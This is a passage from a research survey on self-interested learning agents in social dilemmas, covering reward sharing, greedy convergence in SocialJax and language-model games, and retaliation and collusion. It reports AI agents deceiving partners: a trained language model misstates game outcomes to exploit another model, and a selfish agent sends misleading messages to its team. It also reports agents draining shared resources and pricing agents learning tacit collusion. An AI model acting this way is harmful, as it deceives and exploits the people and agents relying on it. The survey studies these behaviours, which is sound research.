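Incentives alone explain the results in Gift Refinement less well. Agents collect tokens worth 1 each when consumed. Giving a token to another agent turns it into three, and a token can be tripled this way twice. The giver loses 1 and the recipient gains 3, so giving should benefit the giver whenever ρ is above 1/3. Yet the return was only 342 at ρ = 0.75, compared with 505 under a team reward. Guo and colleagues conclude that the incentive to free-ride is especially strong. The rules suggest that giving was also hard to learn, because the giver has to find another agent first and benefits only when the recipient eventually consumes the tokens.

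The amount of concern for others also matters under social value orientation (SVO), another way of mixing rewards. SVO penalizes an agent when the balance between the others' average reward and its own differs from a target. With a target of equal rewards, SVO agents earned 160 in Coins but only 68 in Harvest: Open, no better than selfish agents. With a target tilted further towards the others, their return in Harvest: Open rose to 238. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) also describes adding social preferences to the reward as changing what independent learners converge to.

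### The self-interest level

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, use reward exchange to measure how severe a dilemma is. The self-interest level, s\*, is the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while still preferring to cooperate whatever the others do. A low value means agents have to share much of their reward before they prefer to cooperate.

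In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the self-interest level can be calculated from the payoffs. Say both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. Against a cooperator, cooperating yields 3 after the exchange and defecting yields 5s, so cooperating is better when s is below 0.6. Against a defector, cooperating yields 5(1 − s) and defecting yields 1, so cooperating is better when s is below 0.8. Both conditions must hold, so the self-interest level is 0.6.

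The similarly named selfishness level sets a weaker condition. *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) adds α times the group's total to each player's own payoff and finds the smallest α that makes the joint optimum an equilibrium. Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation and T the payoff for a lone defector. If T is greater than R and the exploited cooperator gets 0, then α = (T − R)/(2R − T). In the game above, α = 2, so a player's own payoff and its partner's are weighted 3 to 2, the same ratio as when each player keeps 60% of its reward. The measures differ in a stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. The selfishness level is therefore 0, but players may still need to share rewards before they would cooperate with a defector.

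In larger environments no one can calculate s\* from a payoff table, so Willis and colleagues estimated it by training. They started with one agent and added others one at a time, all with individual rewards. They then lowered s in stages, continuing to train the same policies, to see when initially selfish agents would change. Each agent had its own PPO network, and each of the five runs used 18 million steps per stage. Their estimate of s\* is the largest s whose total return was not statistically worse than the best total return.

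The researchers applied the method to three Melting Pot environments:

| Environment | Agents | Self-interest level |
|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | none |

The lower estimate for Clean Up corresponds to an exchange ratio of 0.5, which also worked best in *SocialJax*. The results disagree for Harvest, where the lower estimate of 0.29 corresponds to a ratio of 0.4, but even 0.75 fell just short in Harvest: Open. The maps, training methods and standards of success differed. In Commons Harvest, the seven agents never earned as much in total as one agent did alone. The estimate therefore measures how much sharing these learners needed to reach the best outcome they could find, which was well below the joint optimum.

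Greed also depended on group size in the stage where agents joined one by one. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four agents with individual rewards kept the apples growing in all five runs. With five to seven agents, the harvest collapsed. An agent that picks an apple too early gets the whole apple, but all the agents share the loss in regrowth, so each agent's share of the loss shrinks as the group grows. Overharvesting at first raised an agent's own reward, but once all the agents did it, everyone was worse off.

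Whether agents learn to cooperate also depends on their initial policies. When Willis and colleagues started training from policies with no experience of other agents, the agents learned to cooperate even at values of s slightly above the estimated range, though more slowly. Agents that had already learned to act selfishly needed more sharing to stop doing so.

### Low returns without a dilemma

Externality Mushrooms has no self-interest level because it turned out not to be a social dilemma by the researchers' definition. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2, divided among all five agents, so the eater gets only 0.4. Eating green ones can still serve an agent's own interest, because eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow. The other agents later eat the new green ones, and the first agent gets a share each time.

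Eating green mushrooms was therefore better even for a purely self-interested agent. PPO agents that started in the full group still ate almost only red ones. With two agents, a green mushroom gives the eater a reward of 1, the same as a red one, so agents that started in small groups learned to eat green ones and kept doing so as the group grew. Reward exchange didn't help the agents that started in small groups, and their performance fell slightly as s decreased.

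The agents that ate red mushrooms were acting against their own interests, though they would have looked greedy to an observer. They did this because of a learning failure, as in the gridworld stag hunt, even though researchers had designed this environment as a dilemma.

Some of the gaps in *SocialJax* may have a similar cause. In Coop Mining, an agent earns 1 for mining iron alone, while two to four agents that mine gold together earn 8 each. Agents could therefore gain individually by learning to coordinate, and *SocialJax* classes the game as a type of stag hunt. However, when most agents mine gold, an agent that collects the neglected iron can earn even more, so the environment also has a selfish incentive.

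The return of 0 in Clean Up is also lower than selfishness alone would produce. In the version that Willis and colleagues used, agents that already knew how to clean did some cleaning even with individual rewards. Three of them cleaned the river until apples appeared, left to eat, and came back when the apples ran out. In *SocialJax*, apples grow only if at least three agents cooperate, so an agent that tries cleaning alone gets no reward to learn from. The agents in that version probably never discovered even the limited cooperation that would have benefited each of them.

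It is also unclear how many of the greedy outcomes are equilibria. Guo and colleagues mixed policies trained on a team reward, treated as cooperators, with policies trained on individual rewards, treated as defectors. In six of the nine environments, an agent did better by cooperating if all the others cooperated. Cooperation in those environments would be stable once established, and IPPO with individual rewards would have reached the worse of two stable outcomes. In Commons Harvest, by contrast, Willis and colleagues found that an agent always did better by switching to defection, however many others cooperated.

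Both checks compare only a few trained policies, so neither proves that an outcome is an equilibrium. The check can mislead, as it does for Coins, which is among the six even though its rules give an agent a reward of 1 for any coin. An agent whose partner takes only coins of the partner's own colour should therefore gain by picking up nearby coins of both colours. A better check would be to retrain one agent while the others stay fixed, which is the test for the Nash gap.

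### Language models drift the same way

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested whether language models would avoid turning greedy, since they learn some human social norms from their training. They trained small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on three two-player games of ten rounds each.

They used multi-agent GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that needs no critic. It plays K games from the same random starting conditions and compares agent i's return in each game with its average in the others:

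Âᵢ = Gᵢ − (average of Gᵢ over the other K − 1 games)

Here Gᵢ is agent i's discounted return from the current round onwards. If Gᵢ is higher than in the comparison games, training makes what agent i wrote in that round more likely. As in IPPO with individual rewards, the calculation doesn't include the partner's return.

One game was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used above (3, 5, 1 and 0). The researchers called the choices A and B so that models wouldn't recognise the game. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) found that such labels affect play. The larger models it tested cooperated almost every time when the choices were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", whatever the payoffs. With the labels "Circle" and "Square", all four models played an unsteady mixture of the two choices.

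In another game, Split No-Comm, players divide hats, books and balls without talking, and both can see the items' values. In the third, Trust-and-Split, each player receives a rock-paper-scissors hand that the other can't see. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, while the other values each at 1. The players exchange one message each and then state how many coins they want. If the requests add up to more than ten, they receive coins in proportion to their requests.

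The pair does best when both players are honest about their hands and give all ten coins to the player who values them more. That player earns 100 and the other nothing, for an average of 50. Chance decides who gets the winning hand each round, so both do well over many rounds. If both ask for everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. When a player with the losing hand asks for ten coins instead of none, it gains 5 and its partner loses 50.

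Every model family drifted to greedy play in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all models started above the greedy payoff, but their payoffs fell during training. In the other two games, the Qwen models improved at first and then collapsed, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and moved straight to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the trained models still told the truth about their hands but asked for all the coins.

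Piche and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5-7B with the same algorithm on the sum of both players' rewards. In Trust-and-Split, models trained on their own reward earned 27.5 per player per round, and models trained on the sum earned 49.9, with very little variation across eight runs. These are almost exactly the greedy and optimal payoffs. Since the model could learn to cooperate in this game, the individual reward caused the greedy outcome.

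Greedy play is also the equilibrium that backward reasoning predicts when the last round is known. In any single round of Trust-and-Split, a player always gets more by asking for more coins, so both players ask for all of them in the last round, then in the round before it, and so on. Games of uncertain length can also have cooperative equilibria, but the researchers report that training with random game lengths made no observable difference.

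These results come from self-play, in which one model played both sides and was trained on both players' experience. They show that a model trained on its own payoff can become greedy towards a copy of itself. They are weaker evidence about cases where different organisations train different models, which might learn at different speeds or find different strategies.

### Results from 2026

Independent learners given ordinary training with individual rewards do not always turn greedy. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026) trained sequence models, the kind of network behind language models, against a wide variety of other players. The agents came to cooperate, even though each learned independently and had no special mechanism for influencing its partners' learning.

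The variety of partners may explain the different result, but some kinds of variety are not enough. Piche and colleagues had their models play half their games against earlier versions of themselves, and without Advantage Alignment, the paper's main remedy, every run still became greedy. Earlier versions of one model may be too similar to provide the range of behaviour that Weis and colleagues used.

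Another 2026 experiment removed individual rewards. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 120-billion-parameter language model to work as an organisation, with a chief executive and up to eight specialists. Every agent was trained on one shared reward for the whole organisation. During training, the share of team attempts in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%.

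Zarov and colleagues ran no comparison with individual rewards, so their study does not replicate the work by Piche and colleagues. Helping might have increased only because the agents got better at working together. Still, we would expect this result if the reward determines whether agents act to help their partners succeed.

Zarov and colleagues also tested whether the habit carried over to games that were not part of training, with mixed results:

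- In a public goods game, agents decided how much of their money to give to a common fund. The average contribution was 49% after 50 training steps, 81% after 100 and 31% after 150, and it ended at about half. When agents could punish one another, they gave 94% to 97% throughout.
- In a stag hunt for eight players, at least six had to choose the stag for the hunt to succeed, while a hare gave a certain reward. The share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%.
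- In a shared fishery, agents at every stage of training asked for close to the sustainable amount, and the fish stock never collapsed.

In the stag hunt, the agents referred more often to the safety of the hare in their written reasoning, but they did not explicitly express self-interest more often. The decline in cooperation therefore looks more like the caution of learners that can't rely on their partners than like greed. Training on a team reward made these agents more helpful in their own organisation, but it did not make them cooperate reliably elsewhere.

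### Can dilemma benchmarks show how common the problem is?

Individual rewards led to worse group outcomes in all nine *SocialJax* environments and in all three language-model games. These results don't show how often independent learners fail in general, because researchers chose or built the games to have a conflict between individual and group interests. For example, Guo and colleagues set how fast the ores reappear in Coop Mining to make it a social dilemma. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) defines social dilemmas as games in which independently optimised policies fail to reach the best outcome for the group, so independent learners will fail in every game of a benchmark that requires games to meet this definition.

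The checks for a dilemma have a milder form of the same problem. Guo and colleagues took their defectors from agents trained on individual rewards and their cooperators from agents trained on a team reward. If IPPO had learned to cooperate under individual rewards in some environment, there would have been no distinct defectors to test, and the environment would probably not have qualified as a dilemma.

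The experiments tell us more about when greedy outcomes arise than about how often they do. In each clear case, an action that rewards one agent harms others, such as taking a partner's coin or destroying a patch of apples, and the agent can learn that action on its own. The results were different when these conditions changed. Agents in Gathering were less aggressive when apples were abundant, smaller groups preserved the apples in Commons Harvest, and agents in Coins respected each other's colours when the exchange ratio was large enough.

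To estimate how common the problem is, researchers would need to choose tasks before knowing whether they contain a dilemma, for instance by sampling jobs that companies give to groups of agents. They could then compare individual and team rewards on each task and measure the Nash gap. None of the experiments described here used such a sample. Externality Mushrooms comes closest to an unselected case. Its designers intended it as a dilemma, but when Willis and colleagues tested it, it rewarded self-interested agents for eating the mushrooms that everyone shared.

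## How much harm can one greedy agent do to a cooperating group?

In most of the comparisons so far, every agent learned from the same kind of reward, so the whole group either turned greedy or cooperated. When one greedy agent joins a group of cooperators, it may harm them by taking or destroying what they need, or by leading them to stop cooperating too.

A single defector may do a group little harm directly but much more if others copy it. Suppose 100 agents all play the Prisoner's Dilemma with one another, earning 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 if only one defects. The formulas in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* give everyone an average of 3 if all cooperate. If one agent defects, it averages 4.96 and the other 99 average 2.97, a loss of only 0.03 each. But if agents copy whoever earns more, one defector is enough for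 defection to spread until everyone earns 1, as long as every agent interacts with every other.

Experiments differ in which of these losses they can detect. If researchers train policies separately, freeze them and then mix them, any loss comes from the defector's own actions or from reactions already built into the cooperators' policies. Cooperators can learn from the defector's success and start defecting themselves only if they keep training after the policies are mixed.

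Language models can change their behaviour during a conversation without further training. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, had teams of five models argue and then vote on whether to cooperate with a rival team. Replacing one member with a model trained to argue for cooperation raised the cooperation rate from 24.8% to 62.2%, with the other four models unchanged. When the new member could only announce its vote, the rate was 38%. A greedy agent could use the same kind of discussion to argue against cooperation.

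### Schelling diagrams, fear and greed

A Schelling diagram plots what an agent earns by cooperating and by defecting against the number of other agents that cooperate. *Statistical discrimination in learning agents* (2021) gives an example from a rowing game in which agents either paddle properly or flail. If three of the other five players paddle, a newcomer earns about 800 by paddling and about 490 by flailing.

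Let R_c(k) be a cooperator's average payoff when k agents cooperate in total, and R_d(k) a defector's. An agent with k others cooperating chooses between R_c(k + 1) and R_d(k). If defecting pays more when few others cooperate, the motive is fear, because a cooperator risks being exploited or left to work alone. If defecting pays more when many others cooperate, the motive is greed. A game can give agents either motive or both, as three two-player games show. Each cell gives the payoff for cooperating, then for defecting.

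| Game | Partner defects | Partner cooperates | Motive to defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0, 1 | 3, 5 | fear and greed |
| Stag hunt | −1, 2 | 25, 2 | fear |
| Snowdrift | 2, 0 | 3, 4 | greed |

The stag hunt uses the rewards from the gridworld experiment described earlier. In the snowdrift game, each of two drivers gets 4 if the road is cleared. A driver who clears it alone loses 2, and if both work, they split that loss. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (2024) extends both games to more players. In its snowdrift game, an agent should clear the snow if nobody else will, and otherwise leave the work to the others.

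Fear and greed describe why an agent would defect. The harm it causes depends on how steeply the cooperators' payoff falls. When one member of a fully cooperative group of N defects, it gains R_d(N − 1) − R_c(N), and the others together lose

(N − 1) × [ R_c(N) − R_c(N − 1) ]

A weak temptation can therefore go with severe harm, and a strong temptation with little.

*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) also defines a minimum viable coalition size, the smallest number of cooperators at which each one earns more than it would if everyone defected. If the minimum is three in a group of seven, up to four members can defect and the remaining cooperators will still be better off than under universal defection.

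### Apples, rooms and a river

Guo and colleagues used mixed groups of cooperators and defectors to draw Schelling diagrams for the *SocialJax* environments. In Harvest: Open, a single defector severely reduced the other agents' returns.

One defector can do a lot of harm because apples regrow more slowly as a patch thins out, with the average wait for a new apple rising from 40 steps to 1,000. The defector therefore does most of the damage before it takes the last apple, and once it takes that one, the patch never regrows. It can then move on to the next patch, since there are no inner walls to stop it. The cooperators also tend to hold back more when a defector is present, which leaves more apples for it to take.

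Harvest: Closed has the same regrowth rule, but the apples are in two rooms with one entrance each. The walls limit how much of the resource a lone defector can reach, because after emptying one room it has to find the other entrance and go through it. Guo and colleagues found that it took more than one defector to do severe harm there.

In Clean Up, pollution spreads to an average of one river tile every two steps after the start. At least three agents must cooperate to keep the river clean enough for apples to grow. With seven agents, one defector leaves six cooperators, twice the minimum, so the apples keep growing. But if only three agents are cleaning and one of them stops, the harvest ends for everyone. The harm from one defection therefore ranges from moderate to total, depending on how many agents have already stopped cleaning.

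The motive for defecting also differs between these environments. In the Harvest games it is fear, because once some agents overharvest, the others may do better by joining in. In Clean Up it is greed, because an agent gains by defecting when enough others clean, but there are fewer apples to take as the others stop cleaning. Learning agents would have more reason to follow a defector in Harvest than in Clean Up. The diagrams show only these incentives, not how learning agents would respond to them, because the policies in the mixed groups were fixed.

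### A greedy language model with a cooperative partner

Piche and colleagues paired their trained language models in Trust-and-Split, the coin-sharing game from the previous section. The greedy model had trained on its own reward and the cooperative model on the sum of both players' rewards. A third model had trained with Advantage Alignment, which led it to cooperate with cooperators and punish greedy partners. The table gives average rewards per round, from 256 games for each of eight training runs.

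| Pairing | First model | Second model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative with cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 | 99.8 |
| Greedy with cooperative | 50.6 | 17.5 | 68.1 |
| Greedy with reciprocating | 30.0 | 26.2 | 56.2 |
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 | 55.0 |

Against a cooperative partner, the greedy model earned 0.7 more than a cooperative model did, while its partner earned 32.4 less. The partner's loss was about 46 times the greedy model's gain. In the dictator game, the other agents lost about 3.2 points for every point the dictator gained.

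The rules account for most of this loss. A greedy player always asks for all ten coins, while an ideal cooperator asks for ten with the winning hand and none with the losing one. When the greedy player has the winning hand, it earns 100 and the cooperator earns nothing. When it has the losing hand, both ask for ten and get five, which are worth 5 to the greedy player and 50 to the cooperator. On average, the greedy player earns 52.5 and the cooperator earns 25. The trained cooperator earned less than 25, which suggests it sometimes asked for too few coins with the winning hand.

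The models were fixed during these games, so the cooperative model couldn't learn to protect itself. The reciprocating model could already defend itself by withdrawing cooperation, which raised its reward from 17.5 to 26.2 and cut the greedy model's from 50.6 to 30.0. But the pair's total reward also fell, from 68.1 to 56.2, which is almost as low as the total for two greedy models.

A greedy model can also learn to exploit a particular partner. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on its own reward against a fixed 120-billion-parameter model set to use little reasoning. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to earn more at the larger one's expense. It sometimes misstated which hand had won, and the larger model accepted the claim.

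### One self-interested agent in a communicating team

An earlier experiment tested what happens when the cooperators can adapt. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained teams to maximise their total reward while exchanging learned messages in the form of lists of numbers. They then replaced one member with an agent that maximised only its own reward, and trained it while the rest of the team stayed fixed. Finally, they let the team resume training.

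The experiments used three grid tasks. In the first, six agents had to visit every free cell, and only the first visit to each cell earned a reward. The second limited the rewards to one side of the map. In the third, sixteen agents had to reach separate goals without occupying the same cell. The table gives average returns per agent.

| Task | Original team | Rest of team, fixed | Selfish agent, team fixed | Rest of team, adapted | Selfish agent, team adapted |
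|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 67.1 | 45.6 | 103.7 | 60.8 | 32.9 |
| Split coverage | 52.9 | 34.8 | 90.9 | 50.8 | 10.4 |
| Path planning | 29.1 | 8.9 | 37.7 | 27.1 | 5.6 |

In the coverage task, the self-interested agent earned 36.6 more than an original team member, while its five teammates lost a total of 107.5, about three times as much. In path planning, it earned only 8.6 more, which is small compared with the variation between episodes, but its fifteen teammates had a large combined loss of 303.

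Most of this harm came through the messages. When the self-interested agent couldn't send any, it earned 45.5, 27.6 and 17.8 in the three tasks, less than an ordinary member of the original team, and its teammates lost much less. When it could send messages, it learned to misrepresent its own situation, and the others acted on the false information. In a version where the agents worked in separate areas and didn't compete for rewards, its messages made no difference to performance.

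Once the team could adapt, it regained most of what it had lost, and the self-interested agent did worse than it had without messages. The team recovered because the teammates still shared a reward and only had to stop relying on one misleading source. Blumenkamp and Prorok left training both sides at once to future work, so the experiment doesn't show whether the self-interested agent would have found a new way to mislead the team.

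The self-interested agent also had a stronger learning signal than an independent learner. Its update included the effect of its messages on its teammates' actions, whereas IPPO with individual rewards adjusts only the probabilities of the agent's own actions. An independent learner might find such messages more slowly or not at all.

### A lone free-rider and a coalition

*Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) found that a free-rider usually gained the most relative to its fair share when it was the only one. In the paper's game, six agents share one unit of a resource at each of 100 steps. Each agent either claims the unit or yields. A sole claimer gets all of it. If several agents claim, a fraction c is wasted and they split the rest equally. If nobody claims, the unit goes to the agent with the least so far.

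Savcı measures exploitation by the free-riding ratio

ρ = (N × free-riders' total) / (n × everyone's total)

where N is the number of agents and n the number of free-riders. A value of 1 means that the free-riders got exactly their fair share. The maximum is N/n, which they reach by taking everything.

A cooperator with the least so far gets nothing if it yields to a free-rider, but gets (1 − c)/2 if it also claims. Contesting is therefore worthwhile at that step whenever c is below 1, although it wastes part of the unit. Savcı trained cooperators to estimate from the others' behaviour how many free-riders were present and to contest accordingly. Savcı then fixed the cooperators' policy and trained new free-riders against it, with these results for ρ:

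| Free-riders | c = 0.3 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.7 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.51 | 1.60 |
| Two | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Three | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At worst, the lone free-rider took about 27% of the resource instead of its fair share of 17%. Savcı explains that larger coalitions of free-riders gain less because fewer cooperators are left to exploit. Free-riders that claim at the same step also have to share the unit.

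Part of the pattern comes from the scale, since the maximum ρ is 6 for one free-rider, 3 for two and 2 for three. As a share of the largest possible excess over 1, the results at c = 0.3 are 4%, 6% and 7%, so the larger coalitions did slightly better there. At the other three levels of c, the lone free-rider is still the worst case.

The low ratios also depend on the cooperators being willing to contest the resource. Against a team that had learned to yield for the sake of fairness, a lone free-rider took everything, giving a ρ of 6. The group's total reward stayed the side same because a sole claimer receives the whole unit, so this extreme redistribution lacks the loss in total reward that defines selfish convergence. When cooperators contest, shares become more equal but part of the resource is lost. In Savcı's main tests with a trained free-rider, the group received 83% to 96% of the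 resource.

Those free-riders had learned to avoid punishment. At two of the waste levels, Savcı found that they claimed almost nothing in the first three quarters of an episode and took most of their extra share near the end. A simple program that always claimed did better, with ρ rising from 1.28 at c = 0.3 to 3.93 at c = 0.9, where it took about two thirds of the resource. At c = 0.9, a cooperator that contests gets only 0.05 of a unit, so it has little reason to keep contesting.

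A lone free-rider is also harder to notice in a larger group. When Savcı put the policy trained for six agents into groups of 24, ρ reached 8.8 at c = 0.9, so one agent took 37% of the resource. In groups of 48, the cooperators hardly contested for about the first 30 steps. Each policy averages over everyone's behaviour, so one agent's claims have less weight as the group grows. When the number of free-riders grew in proportion to the group, the same policy worked well.

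### Control over the shared resource

Schelling diagrams treat agents as interchangeable, but in the dictator game, which agent defects matters more than how many do. If agent 2 switches to task 3 while the others follow (1, 2, 3) in state 1, agent 2 loses 0.5 per step and agent 3 loses 1, but only agent 1, the dictator, can move the game to a worse state.

A shared resource can be so fragile that any one user can ruin it. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) had four language models share a renewable resource for up to 12 rounds. When all four cooperated, the two strongest models tested always lasted the full 12 rounds. With one uncooperative member, the resource typically collapsed within one to seven rounds. That member had no special rights, but the researchers designed it to be disruptive, so the results don't show what self-interested learning would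 produce.

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) varied the power of one agent directly. The agents were prompted language models that saw a summary of earlier rounds but did not learn, since their weights never changed. Four copies of a model shared a pool that started at $120. After each round, whatever remained doubled, up to a limit of $120, but the pool collapsed if less than $12 remained. An agent earned a third of what it took plus a quarter of what the group left behind.

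Borah compared groups of four equally powerful agents with groups in which one agent had extra power. The last column gives the average fall, across eleven models, in the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds.

| Leader | Powers | Fall in survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Boss | moves last, may take up to $30 like everyone else | 34.5% |
| King | moves last, may take everything left | 72.7% |
| King who can misreport | also tells the others how much the pool holds | 87.3% |

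The rules make a king more dangerous than a boss. If the other three each take their sustainable share of $15 in the first round, $75 remains. A king can take all of it and end the game immediately, while a boss can take only $30, and the remaining $45 doubles to $90. If the others keep to their sustainable shares, rounded down to multiples of $3, a boss that always takes as much as it can needs four rounds to empty the pool.

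Both kinds of harm appeared in the king games. With GPT-4o-mini, the subordinates never took more than their sustainable share, but the king took about 96% of what was left and the pool collapsed in the first round. With GPT-5, the subordinates exceeded their share in 64% of their decisions, compared with 8% among equals. In their written reasoning, they often treated cooperation as futile under an unrestrained king. The rise from 8% to 64% somewhat overstates the change in their behavior, because the sustainable share shrinks with the pool, so an agent that keeps taking the same amount will eventually exceed it.

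The words "king" and "peasant" don't seem to explain the results. When Borah replaced them with neutral labels for two models, every GPT-4o-mini run still collapsed and GPT-4o still lasted all 12 rounds. GPT-4o's king usually took little until the last round, so a model with the power to ruin the group didn't always use it.

Emptying the pool early also hurt the king. If all four agents take $15 a round, each earns $20 a round, or $240 over the game. A king that takes the remaining $75 in the first round earns $25 and then nothing. A patient, self-interested king would preserve the pool until the last round, so the kings that emptied it at once were shortsighted. An agent that controls a shared state is most dangerous when it has no such reason for restraint, like the dictator, which keeps earning 3 a step after it has ruined the others' prospects.

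## When do self-interested learners cooperate instead?

A self-interested agent has a reason not to harm others if doing so would lose it more reward later than it gains now. The dictator loses nothing later, because it earns 3 a step however badly the other agents do. In many other games, the harmed agents can reduce the offender's later reward by refusing to cooperate, but only if the agents meet repeatedly and their policies can depend on what happened before.

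### How retaliation makes cooperation pay

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier to show the missing gradient term, an agent that cooperates loses 1 and its partner gains 2. The general version, with a cost c and a larger benefit b, is the donation game. Two cooperators each earn b − c per round, and two defectors earn nothing. In any single round, an agent saves c by defecting.

Suppose the game has no known last round and both agents follow grim trigger, which means cooperating until the partner defects and then defecting forever. An agent that keeps cooperating earns b − c in every round. An agent that defects earns b once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is better when

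(b − c)/(1 − γ) > b, which simplifies to γ > c/b

With b = 2 and c = 1, cooperation requires a discount factor γ above 1/2. At γ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 10 and defection 2. At γ = 0.3, cooperation is worth only about 1.4, so an impatient agent defects. The threat of permanent defection is credible because an agent whose partner will always defect can do no better than defect too.

Grim trigger works poorly for learners because one exploratory defection ends cooperation permanently. Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, is more forgiving. An agent repeats its last action if its partner cooperated and changes it if its partner defected. After one agent defects, both defect for one round and then return to cooperation. The defector gains c immediately and loses b − c in the next round, so cooperating is better when γ(b − c) > c, or γ > c/(b − c). With b = 5 and c = 1, γ must be above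 1/4. With b = 2 and c = 1, even the most patient agent would defect because one round of punishment is too mild.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derived both thresholds for Q-learning and for an actor-critic method. They proved that learning returns to a joint policy after small disturbances if, in every situation an agent can observe, the action the policy prescribes gives that agent a strictly higher return than any other action. Tit-for-tat doesn't meet this condition, because after a single defection two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting forever, and if γ is above c/b, either would get a higher return by forgiving.

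In simulations with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.999, Geng and colleagues started pairs of Q-learners with estimates that favoured defection. Over 100 runs, the agents moved from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift. Valuing future rewards helped these independent learners escape mutual defection, but only because each could see what both had done in the previous round.

### Why agents 2 and 3 don't retaliate

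In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can retaliate without losing reward in that round, because defecting is also its best action for the round. In the dictator game, agents 2 and 3 could hurt agent 1 only by blocking its task, and they would lose their own small reward by doing so.

The other agents can tell that agent 1 has defected, because only its choice of task 2 leads to state 2. But the equilibrium analysis showed that they would need memory to follow a plan that made blocking worthwhile, and the agents in the experiment had none.

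A change of state can itself discourage defection if the defector suffers from it too. Geng and colleagues studied a donation game with a productive state, where cooperation gives the partner 5, and a degraded state, where it gives only 2. The cooperator gives up 1 in either state. Any defection leads to the degraded state, and mutual cooperation leads back to the productive one. A defector keeps 1 now but receives 3 less from its partner in the next round, so unconditional cooperation is stable for γ above 1/3. Agents need to observe only the current state. The dictator loses nothing in the worse states of its game, so it has no reason to protect state 1, however patient it is.

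### Two Q-learners with different learning settings

Even when mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, mutual defection is one too, and the learning settings affect which one the agents reach. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that varied the learning rate α and the discount factor γ for two Q-learners. Each agent received 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it received 1.2 and its partner received −0.2. Each agent took a random action 1% of the time.

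| Learning settings | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Low α and high γ | High cooperation |
| Low α and low γ | Low to moderate cooperation |
| Other combinations | Defection |

With a low learning rate, one bad round changes an estimate only slightly, so agents keep more of what they have learned. In the cooperative region, the agents used win-stay, lose-shift. Near the borders between regions, one agent could earn noticeably more than the other, so the settings affected how the agents divided the rewards as well as how much they earned.

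*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that, under explicit conditions, two Q-learners can move from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift, whether or not they keep exploring. The proof depends on self-play. Without self-play, simulations still produce cooperation most of the time, although the agents alternate between strategies.

Cooperation between short-sighted agents needs a different explanation, because an agent with γ near 0 would always gain by defecting. Geng and colleagues found a mechanism that can produce cooperation even when agents have no memory and no reason to cooperate. Two Q-learners with identical starting estimates tend to switch actions together. When both switch to defection, their estimates of its value soon fall towards the payoff from mutual defection, and both switch back to cooperation. In effect, each agent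 compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection and rarely experiences the gain from defecting alone.

This kind of cooperation requires optimistic starting estimates and an exploration rate below 1 − √(c/b), about 29% when b is twice c. If agents explore more than that, they learn that defection earns a higher reward, and cooperation disappears. A high rate of cooperation therefore doesn't prove that agents have learned to reciprocate, because they may just have failed to learn that defecting would earn more.

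### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Economists have studied the same distinction in simulated markets. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, trained pairs of independent Q-learners to set prices. Each learner's reward was its own firm's profit, its state was the pair of prices from the previous period, and its discount factor was 0.95. With 15 possible prices, each learner had 225 states and 3,375 values to learn.

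The researchers measured cooperation by the profit gain, which is 0% if the firms earn the one-shot Nash equilibrium profit and 100% if they earn as much as a monopoly. Across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration settings, the average gain ranged from 70% to 90%. The agents had no instruction to cooperate and could communicate only through their prices.

Cooperation depended on memory and patience. Without memory of past prices, agents earned little more than the competitive profit. When the discount factor fell to 0.35, the profit gain dropped from over 80% to 16%. The gain rose slightly at even lower discount factors, which theory doesn't predict. Cooperation was also harder with more sellers, and the gain fell from 85% for two firms to 64% for three and 56% for four.

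Calvano and colleagues tested what kept prices high by freezing the trained policies and forcing one firm to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its price too, and both prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the deviating firm's discounted profit in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3% to 4%. The researchers concluded that the agents had learned to punish defection and then resume cooperation.

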